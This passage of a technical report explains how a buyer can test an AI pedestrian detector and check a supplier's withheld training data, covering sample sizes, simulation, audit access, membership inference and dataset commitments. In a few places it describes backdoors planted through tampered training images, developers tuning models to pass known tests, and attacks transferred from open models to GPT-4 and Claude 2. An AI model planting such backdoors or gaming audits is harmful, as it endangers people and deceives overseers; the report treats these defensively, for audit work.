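If the yard ignored the conditions, the 6,000 tests would support an upper bound of one in 2,000 on the miss rate. But 100 clean tests on rainy nights are consistent with a miss rate as high as 3 per cent in that condition. A tenth of the yard's encounters happen on such nights, so the overall rate could be three in 1,000. In general, when no test produces a miss, the bound is three times the largest ratio of a condition's share of encounters to its number of tests. If 3,000 clean tests were divided among the conditions in the same proportions as the yard's encounters, every ratio would be the same and the bound would be one in 1,000, a third of the bound from the 6,000 tests.

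The shares of encounters also need evidence. If rainy nights turned out to be 20 per cent of encounters, the supplier's 6,000 tests would support only six in 1,000. The yard should measure the shares over enough of the year to include its worst weather.

A detector can have a good average miss rate and still be poorly tested in one condition. The 300 rainy-night tests show only that it misses at most 1 per cent of people on such nights. To show a miss rate of at most one in 1,000 for each of the 48 combinations in the yard's data requirements, the supplier would need 2,995 encounters without a miss per combination. That is 143,760 in all, or almost eight years' worth at the yard. A more practical buyer would require the full 2,995 only for the few conditions that matter most.

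Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, show how much an average can hide. They trained a recent object detector on dashcam images and measured how many people it found in 24,650 chances. These were single images, so the rates are much lower than they would be for whole encounters:

| Condition | People in the images | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24,650 | 65% |
| Clear day | 4,242 | 65% |
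| Rainy night | 375 | 58% |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 22 | 23% |

The method by Herd and colleagues keeps a separate estimate, with its uncertainty, for each condition and weights the estimates by how often the conditions occur. The overall estimate for people stays the same, but its uncertainty, on their scale, is about 21 times that of the pooled figure. With only 22 people in fog, the estimate for fog also depends on what the assessor assumed beforehand, and ranges from 22 to 28 per cent. Even 22 may overstate the evidence, because the method treats each person as a separate trial, though several may appear in one image. Mislabelling clear-day results as fog also made the detector appear to work better in fog.

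Some conditions are too rare to test well by random sampling. If a person crouches in the tractor's path on a rainy night once in 500 encounters, a random sample of 3,000 would contain about six cases. The supplier can stage several hundred with volunteers or dummies and give their combined result a weight of 1/500 in the overall average. Staged cases can still be biased, since a volunteer who knows that a tractor is coming may crouch where the tractor can easily detect them.

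### What simulation can add

Developers can simulate far more miles than they can drive. By 2020 the self-driving company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles and simulated more than 10 billion, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020). Testers can also make rare events common in simulation. If crouching people appear in half of the simulated encounters instead of one in 500, the tester counts each time the system misses one as 1/250 of a miss, which gives the right average with far fewer runs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) lists validated simulation models among the typical requirements of such methods.

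A million simulated encounters without a miss would show that the detector misses at most three people in a million inside the simulator. To draw conclusions about the yard, the buyer needs to know how often the detector's results there differ from those in the simulator. The supplier can measure this by recreating real encounters in the simulator and comparing each pair of results. The real miss rate is at most the simulated miss rate plus the rate at which the detector misses a real person but finds the simulated one.

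If 300 real encounters and their simulated copies all gave the same result, the detector could still miss a real person and find the simulated one in up to 1 per cent of cases. Reducing that figure to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 matched encounters, as many as a direct test would need. Simulation therefore does not reduce the number of real encounters needed, unless the supplier has another reason to trust the simulator, such as a physical model of how rain affects a lens.

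Simulation is more useful for finding failures than for counting them. It can try thousands of combinations of glare, posture and distance overnight, and the buyer can use the results to decide which conditions to test physically. It can also cover events too dangerous to stage, such as a person falling in front of a moving tractor. A failure in the simulator is worth trying to reproduce in the yard, even if nobody has validated the simulator.

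### The limits of testing alone

Testing before use cannot demonstrate very low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini considered a system with a constant failure rate and an assessor who knows nothing else about it apart from its test record. After the system has run for any period without failing, the assessor can give it only a 50 per cent chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. To expect an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the assessor would first have to observe a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

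Correcting the faults found in testing makes a system more reliable, but further improvement tends to take more and more testing, because the frequent faults show up first and the rare ones remain. In test data from a command-and-control system, making the average time between failures 3.6 times longer took almost 12 times as much testing. A correction can also introduce a new fault, which is one reason to test again after a change.

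Kalra and Paddock applied the same zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that they are no worse, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If the cars were really 20 per cent safer than people, demonstrating the difference would probably take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Reported crashes of any kind are much more common, so 1.6 million miles without one would be enough, and the fleet could drive those in a month. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot establish safety by test-driving alone.

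*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way.

The yard has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its top safety target is at most one collision in 50 years. Showing this directly would take 150 years of collision-free operation at the yard, or one year at 150 similar yards.

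Splitting the target between the detector and the scanner makes the detector's part testable in 60 days. The scanner's part is much harder to test, because the supplier needs 2,995 people whom the detector has missed. If the detector misses one person in 1,000, finding them in ordinary traffic would take about three million encounters, or 164 years. The supplier has to find out what defeats the detector and stage those situations in front of the scanner instead. Covering the camera would be quicker, but it would test the scanner on ordinary people and wouldn't show whether both sensors miss the same ones.

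A tester can learn more from each trial by recording the margin as well as the result. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023) does this for a network that measures how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline. It estimates the whole range of the network's errors instead of counting passes and failures. The yard could record how far away each person was when the detector confirmed them. A test in which the closest person was 15 metres away is more reassuring than one in which several people were at 6.5 metres, though neither contains a miss. Estimating a miss rate from those distances requires an assumption about how often very late detections occur, and a short test has the least data on those detections.

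### Adding what the buyer knew before the test

The zero-failure formula uses only the test results. A buyer often knows more, for example that the developer followed a sound process or that similar products have worked well. Bayesian statistics combines such knowledge with the test results, but it normally requires the assessor to say how likely every possible miss rate is. Zhao and colleagues object that people tend to pick a mathematically convenient answer, which adds assumptions that nobody can justify. When the test produces few or no failures, those assumptions can determine the conclusion.

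Their alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, asks for much less. Suppose the yard is 90 per cent sure before the test that the detector misses at most one person in 10,000, ten times better than the supplier's claim. It has no view on the remaining 10 per cent. The method then considers every set of beliefs that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim. In that worst case, a good detector misses exactly one in 10,000, and a bad one misses just over one in 1,000, where it is hardest to catch. After n clean encounters, the probability that the detector meets the claim is at least

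0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

This reaches 95 per cent after 830 encounters, compared with 2,995 for the test alone. The result depends heavily on the starting figure:

| Confidence before the test that the detector misses at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean encounters needed to claim 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

Using the same human fatality rate as Kalra and Paddock, Zhao and colleagues calculate that the 275 million miles of testing would fall to 69 million if the assessor is already 90 per cent sure that the cars are 100 times safer than people. If the assessor is only 10 per cent sure, the figure rises to 476 million. Bloomfield and colleagues include the method in their safety case templates and note that strong prior confidence could make the testing feasible.

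The 90 per cent needs evidence too, which could come from simulation, from checks on simple hand-written safety functions, or from the record of similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a developer has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor knows nothing else, the chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so 90 per cent requires eight successes in a row. For the yard, a success would be an earlier detector shown to miss no more than one person in 10,000, and each such detector would have needed about 30,000 encounters without a miss. The earlier products would also have to be similar to this one, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity.

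A buyer who cannot see the training data has particularly little basis for prior confidence in the detector. The natural basis would be the records of how the sub-supplier chose its data and trained its models, but the sub-supplier keeps these private. Unless the yard gets other evidence, it should plan for the full 2,995 encounters. It must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the supplier's earlier tests justify the 90 per cent prior confidence, they cannot also count towards the 830 encounters.

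Prior confidence does not carry over easily from one site to another. Zhao and colleagues imagine a car that has driven its 69 million clean miles in one city and then moves to another. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the second city is no more dangerous, the car needs another 19 million clean miles there. If the assessor is only 80 per cent sure, it needs about 170 million, more than it needed in the first city. A supplier who tested at a seaport should therefore expect to do a good deal of testing in the yard, even if the two look alike.

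In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a system safety mailing list, one of those researchers wrote that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

Recent work also shows that the method is conservative only if its assumptions hold. Salako and Muhammad separate two kinds of failure, misses and false alarms. If an assessor can say only that the total failure rate is above some tiny minimum, a good detector might never miss anyone and fail only through false alarms. A single miss rules that out, and on the least favourable reading the detector was never good. Confidence falls to zero, and no finite number of clean trials restores it. If the assessor can justify a minimum for each kind of failure, confidence can recover, but in one example this takes about 1,000 times as many trials as an analysis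 that combines them. The figures are illustrative and don't come from a real vehicle, but the examples still give a buyer good reason to insist on separate counts of misses and false alarms.

Salako and Zhao (2022) report in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that wrongly assuming tests are independent sometimes matters little and sometimes leads to dangerously optimistic claims. Salako and Muhammad model an assessor who is not quite certain that tests are independent. As clean results accumulate, this assessor's confidence rises, then falls towards zero. A very long clean run could come from a good detector or from a mediocre one that has stayed in easy conditions, and in the worst case, the second explanation gets more weight as the run grows. Repeating similar encounters cannot distinguish between the two explanations, so the yard would do better to spread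 its 3,000 encounters over different seasons, shifts and people.

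## What can be judged when the training data is withheld

The yard has to plan for 2,995 clean encounters because it cannot see how the sub-supplier chose its images and trained the detector. Most outside evaluators are in the same position. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), evaluators of the leading AI companies' models "rarely — if ever" receive the training data. They can learn a good deal about how a model behaves, but much less about why it behaves that way.

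### Why suppliers refuse, and why some cannot comply

A supplier may have one or more of these reasons to refuse:

- **Trade secrets.** *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that AI companies are becoming more restrictive about their data as more of them compete.
- **Copyright.** A government official told Powell and Oswald that worries about copyright and intellectual property keep suppliers from being fully open. A firm that copied images from the web may fear a lawsuit if it shows them.
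- **Licences.** A firm that licensed its images may have no right to pass them on.
- **Privacy.** Photographs of identifiable people are personal data. Even European regulators may handle such data only as far as is necessary and proportionate, as Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out.
- **Classification.** Military images may be secret.
- **Embarrassment.** Deeper access could expose poor performance or careless risk management, and so lead to bad publicity or legal liability, according to Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

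The buyer should ask the supplier to state in writing its reason for withholding the data, because what the buyer can negotiate depends on that reason. A supplier worried about privacy can still report how many images it has for each condition, and one with classified images may be able to show them to someone with a security clearance.

Some suppliers do not have the training data. The tractor's supplier bought a finished detector and may never have had the images. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes a company that deploys another firm's model as typically having the logs and settings but not the model's parameters or training data. A sub-supplier that started from a downloaded model likewise lacks the data used to train that model. A supplier that cannot produce the data cannot have checked it either, so the buyer should discount any assurance the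 supplier gives about it.

### What the buyer loses

| What the training data would help to show | Can other evidence replace it? | Best substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the supplier tested on images it had trained on | Fully, for measuring performance | New images, collected after the supplier has fixed the version |
| Which conditions the data barely covers | Partly | The supplier's counts; the buyer's own results by condition |
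| Whether the labels are correct | Partly | The buyer's own labels for its test; errors in the training labels show up only through the mistakes they cause |
| Where the data came from, and whether anyone tampered with it | Not by testing | Records, or inspection by a party both sides trust |
| Where the model is likely to fail | Partly | Searches for failures; the supplier's log of errors |

New images don't show whether the supplier's own score was honest, but the yard no longer needs that score.

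Tampering is the hardest thing to check for without the training data. An attacker who altered a few training images might teach the detector to ignore anyone wearing a certain badge, and tests in which nobody wore the badge would not reveal this. Casper and colleagues report that tests using only inputs and outputs are unreliable at finding such backdoors, so a buyer cannot rule them out by testing alone. Someone with the training data could look for the altered images.

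Training data is of limited use for predicting failures. Cen and Alur explain that the same data can produce models with very different accuracy and robustness, depending on the design and the training settings. If the sub-supplier's images included no rainy nights, the yard would have a good reason to test the detector on rainy nights, but it would still have to run the test to find out how it performs.

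### What each level of access supports

Names for levels of access are not standard. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* counts training data as part of white-box access, but Casper and colleagues put it in a separate category, "outside-the-box". *AI Forensics* uses "grey-box" to mean access to logs and settings, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it to mean access to some of the model's internal values and the ability to train it further. A contract should therefore list the items the buyer will receive instead of relying on a label such as "grey-box".

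In **black-box queries**, the yard submits images and records what the detector reports. The results can support a claim about the rate of misses or false alarms in the conditions tested, and can prove that a particular failure exists. They cannot show why the detector failed or rule out other failures. The yard can run the same test on every bidder's detector, whatever its design.

The yard needs to query the detector separately from the tractor. If it can only watch the whole machine, it cannot tell whether the detector or the laser scanner made the tractor stop. A detector that missed one person in 50 could appear to work perfectly for months because the scanner caught the people it missed.

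**Output scores.** A detector gives each possible person a score, usually between 0 and 1, and reports those above a threshold. Suppose two detectors each find all 300 people in a test with a threshold of 0.5. If one scores most of them at 0.95 and the other scores most at 0.55, the second is much closer to missing people. Scores can support a claim about this margin, and the yard can use them to work out the misses and false alarms at a different threshold. A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90 per cent chance that a person is there only if someone has checked the scores against real results.

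A tester with white-box access can use the model's parameters to calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the score, and so search directly for failures. According to Casper and colleagues, this finds weaknesses in vision systems much more effectively than unguided black-box search. A search that finds no failures gives stronger support to a claim that the detector withstands a defined kind of change, such as a patch of glare up to a certain size. A tester can also look for internal patterns that correspond to features such as a bright jacket, though Casper and colleagues call these methods imperfect. The parameters alone do not reveal which images the developer used for training.

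**Documents and staff** support claims about how the developer worked. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook's news feed, where around 2017 one formula gave emotional reactions five times the weight of a "like". This amplified emotional posts, and the company did not detect the problem until 2019. Someone who had read the training procedure could have questioned that weighting earlier. The yard could ask how heavily training penalised a missed person compared with a false alarm. But documents do not establish how the finished detector behaves.

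### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing, in which the auditor sees only a system's inputs and outputs, is not enough for a rigorous audit. Nobody can try every possible input, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter, and the results reflect those guesses. A developer who knows the test can adjust the model to pass it without fixing the underlying flaw. When a black-box test finds a failure, it gives little help in tracing the cause. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have access to the model's internals and the developer's records, and to report what access they had so that readers can judge the result.

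Cen and Alur ask what auditors can prove with each kind of access. They compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the parameters to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component. The same data, training procedure or design can produce many different models, so only tests of the finished model give direct evidence of what it does. They conclude that every auditor needs at least black-box access, and that access to the whole development process is often unnecessary. But they add that auditors often need more than black-box access, and that black-box tests cannot show whether a developer followed good practice.

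The two positions are closer than the titles suggest, because Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful and Cen and Alur accept that they are sometimes insufficient. The access a buyer needs depends on the claim. The yard can test a claimed miss rate of one in 1,000 by querying the detector on a fair sample of encounters. To judge a claim that the detector has no serious weakness outside that sample, the yard also needs the internals or the records, and even those may not be enough. Cen and Alur go too far when they call black-box results "guaranteed to be faithful" to behaviour in practice, because the supplier might deliver a different version from the one it submitted for testing.

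Work since 2024 has mostly supported the case for deeper access without settling how much it adds. *Frontier AI Auditing* expects access to internals and training data to become more important as evaluators reach the limits of black-box analysis. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* observes that growing secrecy makes black-box methods more desirable, which is a reason to improve them but doesn't make them sufficient. Neither Casper and colleagues nor Cen and Alur had two teams audit the same system with different levels of access, a comparison that would show how many more failures the team with deeper access found. Much of the debate also concerns large language models, which accept a far wider range of requests than a detector that only has to find people in a yard.

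### Collecting fresh data

The most valuable substitute for the training data is a new independent test set. The supplier first fixes the version of the detector it intends to deliver, so it cannot have trained that version on the new recordings. The yard then records encounters in each condition that matters. Two people label each recording without seeing the detector's output, and a third settles disagreements. The yard then runs the detector on the recordings and counts the misses in each condition.

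Labelling is hardest at night, because the labellers may also be unable to see a person the detector misses. A thermal camera beside the ordinary one would give the labellers a second record of who was there.

Ellis and colleagues warn that accuracy on a test set can inspire too much confidence, because it predicts future performance only if future data resemble past data. For example, a test that ends in September doesn't show how the system will perform on wet nights in December.

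### Searching for the point of failure

A buyer can also search for the boundary where the detector's performance breaks down. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends looking where a model's output changes rapidly.

The yard could do a simple version by hand. It puts a crouching dummy 8 metres from the camera and varies the lighting, measured in lux. The detector finds the dummy at 20 lux and misses it at 4. The yard then tries the midpoint, 12 lux, and the detector finds the dummy. It also finds the dummy at 8 lux but misses it at 6. After five tests, the yard knows the limit is between 6 and 8 lux and can check whether any part of its site is darker. It should repeat the tests near the limit, where results will vary.

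When rain, distance and posture also vary, a program has to choose the next test, usually in simulation. The program's search does not give a miss rate, because it deliberately looks for hard cases, and the same is true of any test on cases chosen to be hard.

### Changing one thing at a time

A tester can alter images that the detector handles correctly and run them again. The guidebook describes automatic domain randomization, in which software varies conditions such as lighting, weather and sensor noise to produce many test scenarios. Varying everything at once finds failures quickly, but the tester should change only one condition at a time to find a cause.

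Suppose the yard takes 200 images in which the detector finds a worker in a yellow jacket, and recolours the jackets grey. The detector now misses 40 of the workers. The editing might have caused the misses, so the yard also tries recolouring a similar area of a trailer in each image instead of the jacket, and the detector misses only two workers. The detector therefore seems to rely on jacket colour. The sub-supplier's training data may have included few images of people in ordinary clothes, but the test does not prove that.

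Casper and colleagues warn that many black-box methods for explaining a model's decisions fail to identify real causes. The yard should therefore confirm the finding by having the same people walk past the camera in both kinds of jacket.

### Comparing the detector with another model

The yard can run a second, publicly available detector on the same recordings. If the two disagree on 300 of 10,000 images, staff can check those 300 instead of labelling all 10,000. If only the second detector finds a person, the supplier's detector probably missed them.

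If the second model's makers had published its parameters, the yard would have full access to it and could use white-box methods to find changes that defeat it, then try those changes on the supplier's detector. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on the language models GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from attacks developed on open models.

When the two detectors agree, they may both be wrong, particularly if their developers used the same public images. Suppose the second detector misses 10 per cent of people overall, but 80 per cent of those the supplier's detector misses. Checking the disagreements would then reveal only a fifth of the people the supplier's detector missed.

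### Testing whether an image was in the training data

Membership inference tests are statistical tests that estimate whether a model was trained on a particular item. They work because models often respond more confidently to items they were trained on. A buyer might hope to use one to check whether the supplier's test images were also training images.

Park and Kang (2020), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Object Detection Models*, adapted the idea to detectors:

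1. They trained a stand-in detector on images of their own choosing, so they knew which images it had trained on.
2. For each image, they drew the stand-in's predicted boxes on a blank canvas, brighter for higher scores.
3. They trained a second model to tell the canvases of training images from those of unseen images.
4. They applied that model to the canvases of the detector under investigation.

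The method needs output scores and all the overlapping boxes that a finished product normally filters out. It was correct about 62 to 74 per cent of the time for normally trained detectors, and 90 per cent for one that had largely memorised its training images.

For a pedestrian detector, the method was 71.4 per cent accurate. The dataset had 614 training images and 288 test images, so answering "training" every time would have scored 68 per cent. Park and Kang also report an average recall of 63 per cent, the mean of the method's success rates on training images and on unseen ones. If their evaluation kept the dataset's proportions, these figures imply that the method correctly identified about 86 per cent of the training images but wrongly flagged about 60 per cent of the unseen ones as training images. A yard that used it on 1,000 images the sub-supplier had never trained on could expect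 about 600 to be wrongly flagged.

Newer tests for whether an item was in the training data are stronger, but false positives remain the main problem. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) argues for judging these tests by how many training items they identify while wrongly flagging almost nothing. One common older test identified none at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) explains that one reason for errors is that a model may be confident about an easy image it has never seen and unsure about a hard one from its training set.

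Membership inference tests often wrongly flag unseen items that resemble training items, as Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, measured this error using a language model they had trained on news articles. They set their test to wrongly flag 1 per cent of unseen articles when the training data contained no near-copies of them. When it did contain near-copies, the test wrongly flagged 99.7 per cent.

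This would make the test useless as evidence that a developer had copied a particular article, but it matters less to a buyer. If the sub-supplier trained on one frame of a video and tested on the next, the test score is suspect even though the frames are not identical. Liu and colleagues could reliably tell from their scores whether a model had trained on near-copies. However, their experiments required more than 1,500 trained models and covered text and image classification but not object detectors.

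In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) make the more basic objection that an outsider without the training data cannot measure how often a test wrongly indicates that an item was used in training. That would require training the same model without the disputed item and seeing how it behaves. Testing on newer items that the model cannot have seen does not solve the problem, because they may differ from the disputed item in other ways.

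Zhang and colleagues show that planting random items in advance avoids this problem. Suppose the yard lends the sub-supplier images for setting up the camera, on condition that it does not train on them. Before lending them, the yard picks one of 1,000 meaningless patterns at random and adds it to the images. It later shows the delivered detector all 1,000 patterns and ranks them by the detector's response. If the sub-supplier kept its promise, the chosen pattern has only a one in 1,000 chance of coming first. A lower rank would not show that the sub-supplier kept its promise, because training might leave no measurable trace of the pattern. Zhang and colleagues had generative models in mind, so the yard would first have to check that the method works on a detector.

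*Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating what share of a dataset a developer used to train a model. The method needs no stand-in models, but the researchers have tested it only on image generators. It could eventually help a buyer check whether a supplier had trained on a public test set.

All these methods need a candidate image or collection. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) acknowledges that a negative result does not prove that the developer left an item out of the training set, and that such an audit cannot identify the complete set. A buyer should therefore spend money on fresh encounters first, and treat a positive membership result as a reason to ask questions.

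### What 600 encounters reveal about the yard's detector

Suppose the supplier reports three misses in 10,000 encounters, without a breakdown by condition. That would support the claim of one in 1,000 if the encounters were typical of the yard. To check the conditions that worry it most, the yard records 300 encounters on dry nights and 300 on rainy nights. This takes two months, because only about five encounters a day happen on rainy nights.

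| Condition | Share of the yard's encounters | Encounters tested | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry night | 50% | 300 | 0 |
| Rainy night | 10% | 300 | 9 |

The detector missed 3 per cent of people on rainy nights. Even if it missed no one at other times, it would miss three people in 1,000 overall, or about one a week. That is above the limit, and chance is unlikely to be the reason. The true rate on rainy nights could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 5.6 per cent, and even 1.4 per cent would put the overall rate above the limit.

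The yard asks for the missing breakdown and learns that only 100 of the supplier's 10,000 encounters took place on rainy nights, and that all three misses were among them. The supplier's own tests had therefore found the same 3 per cent miss rate on rainy nights, but it could not be seen in the average over all encounters.

Next, the yard looks at the nine misses. They involve eight people on seven nights, so a single dirty lens or an unusual coat cannot explain them all. In six of the nine, the detector gave the person a score just below its threshold. A lower threshold would have caught those six but also caused more false alarms. The yard also stages 40 approaches at night, once with a dry lens and once with a wet one. The detector misses nobody with the dry lens and six people with the wet one, so drops on the lens are probably part of the cause.

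The yard now has good evidence that this version, with this camera, doesn't meet the claim at the yard's site, but it hasn't shown that the detector is safe on dry nights. With no misses in 300 dry-night encounters, the miss rate on those nights could still be as high as 1 per cent, which would add five misses per 1,000 encounters overall.

The yard also does not know what is wrong with the training data, if anything. The sub-supplier may have had no images of rainy nights, or only artificial ones without drops on the lens. Its labellers may have overlooked people in blurred images and so taught the detector to ignore them. Or the data may be fine, and the sub-supplier may have lost accuracy when it compressed the model to fit the tractor's computer. Each explanation calls for a different repair, and the yard cannot tell whether dust or low sun would cause the same trouble. The sub-supplier's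 counts of real and artificial rainy-night images would help narrow down the explanations.

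## Ways to check training records without handing them over

If the sub-supplier reports how many rainy-night images it trained on, the yard has to decide whether to believe that number. Several arrangements let somebody check it while the images stay with the sub-supplier.

### Sending a person or a program

The simplest arrangement is an inspection at the sub-supplier's office. The yard writes its questions in advance, and the sub-supplier puts the images and labels on a computer with no network connection. The inspector chooses which images to open and takes away only a sheet of answers, after the sub-supplier has checked it for secrets. Suppose the records list 820 rainy-night images. The inspector opens 100 at random and finds that 71 are artificial and that none of those 71 show drops on the lens. This would be useful to the yard, because its own trials suggested that a wet lens was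 part of the problem.

A sub-supplier that won't let the yard's staff inspect its records may accept an outside laboratory, or someone with a security clearance if the images are secret. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) suggests third-party assessments for customers who need to know that a dataset meets some requirement but don't need its full details. The yard should still write the questions, because a report that the data is "adequate" wouldn't show whether it covers rain.

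The yard can also send the sub-supplier a program to run on the training data. The sub-supplier reads the code to make sure it copies no images, runs it and returns the resulting table of counts. The program can count rainy nights only if somebody recorded the weather. The sub-supplier may also limit the number of queries, since the yard can sometimes learn a secret by subtracting one harmless total from another.

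In an escrow arrangement, the sub-supplier deposits a sealed copy of its data, code and logs with a neutral agent, who releases it only after an agreed event, such as a serious accident or the sub-supplier's bankruptcy. The agent should open the deposit once at the start to check that the files are complete and readable.

| Arrangement | What the yard gets | What it must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
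| Inspection on site | Answers based on the images themselves | That the sub-supplier shows the real, complete dataset | A few days of an expert's time |
| Third party | The same answers, second-hand | The same, plus the third party's skill and independence | A higher fee, and time to agree on who does it |
| Yard's program on the sub-supplier's computers | Counts | That the sub-supplier ran the program unchanged on the real data | A few hours of work on each side |
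| Escrow | Evidence for a later investigation | That the deposit matches what the sub-supplier used | Storage and the agent's fee |

These methods need no new technology. Manufacturers have long inspected their suppliers' factories, and software buyers have long used escrow for source code. Training data is harder to place in escrow because it can be very large and the sub-supplier may have no right to pass it on.

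### Bills of materials for AI

The yard can ask for documents before it pays for an inspection. One of Powell and Oswald's sources called the origin of data the "biggest issue" with third-party AI.

 

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is an inventory, usually machine-readable, of the models, datasets and software in a product. It extends the software bill of materials, a similar list for ordinary programs. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) advises buyers of software, including AI, to request one. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which published the same guidance, notes that AI may need additional entries.

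The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of national cybersecurity agencies, proposed such entries in May 2026. The proposal followed an outline in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The group suggests recording each dataset's name, description, content, identifier, hash (a short code calculated from the file), provenance, statistical properties, sensitivity, dependencies and licence. Provenance covers where the data came from, how people collected, cleaned and labelled it, and how they made any artificial data. The entries for a model include its hash, training methods and any earlier model it started from.

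A full bill for the yard's detector would therefore disclose the artificial rain and any downloaded starting model. But it might omit the number of images in each condition, because the examples given for statistical properties are figures such as the mean and the variance. The yard should ask for an extra entry listing the number of images for each of its 48 combinations of posture, light, weather and distance.

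The G7 list is voluntary, and Friedman and Leiserson object that this makes it hard to treat as a minimum. They would start with entries that most suppliers can already complete, such as a dataset's name, version, licence and immediate supplier. They consider a dataset's original sources and processing history harder to provide, because a firm that bought the data may not know them, and many large AI developers treat them as trade secrets. They want suppliers to record such gaps as "known unknowns". If a supplier writes "unknown" for the starting model, the yard knows to ask about it, whereas it might overlook a missing entry.

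An AIBOM or a data card is only its author's statement. The G7 list includes the author's digital signature, which shows who signed the document and that nobody has changed it since. The signature would still be valid if an employee had typed 8,200 rainy-night images instead of 820. The hash is more useful because anyone with access to the file can recalculate it.

### Committing to a dataset before the test

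A commitment binds a supplier to the contents of a dataset without revealing them. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code under SHA-256, a widely used hash function. Adding a full stop to the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" changes the start of its SHA-256 code from d7a8fbb3 to ef537f25.

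In the invented example, with made-up codes, a commitment could work like this:

1. In March, before the yard tests the detector, the sub-supplier hashes each of its 40,000 training images together with its label.
2. It adds a secret random number to the list of 40,000 codes, hashes the whole list, and sends the yard the result, 7c41e2. The random number stops anyone from testing guesses about the data against the code.
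3. In June, after the detector fails on rainy nights, the sub-supplier quietly adds 500 rainy-night images to the dataset before the inspection.
4. The inspector asks for the random number, repeats the calculation on the images in front of her and gets e09b57. The codes differ, so this is not the dataset from March.

Hashing is a mature technology and costs almost nothing. Friedman and Leiserson warn that hashing can be awkward for very large or scattered collections, but a detector's images are usually manageable.

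The sub-supplier can also commit in a way that lets it reveal a few images at a time. It builds a Merkle tree by hashing the codes in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one code remains. To show that an image was among the 40,000, the sub-supplier needs to reveal only that image and 16 codes. The inspector could choose 300 images at random and check their labels. If all 300 were correct, she could be 95 per cent confident that at most 1 per cent of the labels in the dataset were wrong.

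### Retracing the training run

A commitment doesn't show that the sub-supplier trained the detector on the committed data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a way to check this, which they call proof-of-training-data:

1. Before training, the developer hashes every item and combines the codes with a random number to produce a "seed". The seed determines the model's initial parameters and the order in which training uses the data.
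2. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the parameters, called checkpoints.
3. The verifier receives the data, code, settings and checkpoints, and recalculates the seed.
4. The verifier measures the model's errors on a sample of the data at each checkpoint. Models do unusually well on items from the latest stretch of training, so the pattern of errors should match the claimed order.
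5. The verifier repeats a few suspicious stretches of training and compares the results with the checkpoints.

The seed stops a dishonest developer from working backwards from the finished model to a false history. Changing a single item would produce a completely different order, which the checkpoints would not match.

Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a language model with 124 million parameters, and found the same pattern of errors in models with up to 1 billion. Their new tests add about 1.3 per cent to the computation needed for training when they use a 1 per cent sample of the data. This figure doesn't include the computation needed to repeat stretches of training.

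In one experiment, Choi and colleagues added undisclosed text to a single stretch of training. The sampling test in step 4 found nothing, because a verifier cannot test items it doesn't know about. But the parameters had changed unusually much during that stretch, and repeating that training exposed the addition. The researchers acknowledge that a modest addition in a few stretches would escape detection, so the method cannot rule out a handful of images planted by an attacker.

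The yard would face further obstacles. The experiments covered only language models, and the tests may need adjusting for image models, which often train many times on the same data. The developer has to fix the seed before training, so nobody can apply the full method to an existing detector. If the sub-supplier started from a downloaded model, the initial parameters came from that model, not the seed.

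The verifier also sees everything the sub-supplier wants to keep private. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The verifier might then hold only hashes outside the cluster.

### Proving the calculation without showing the data

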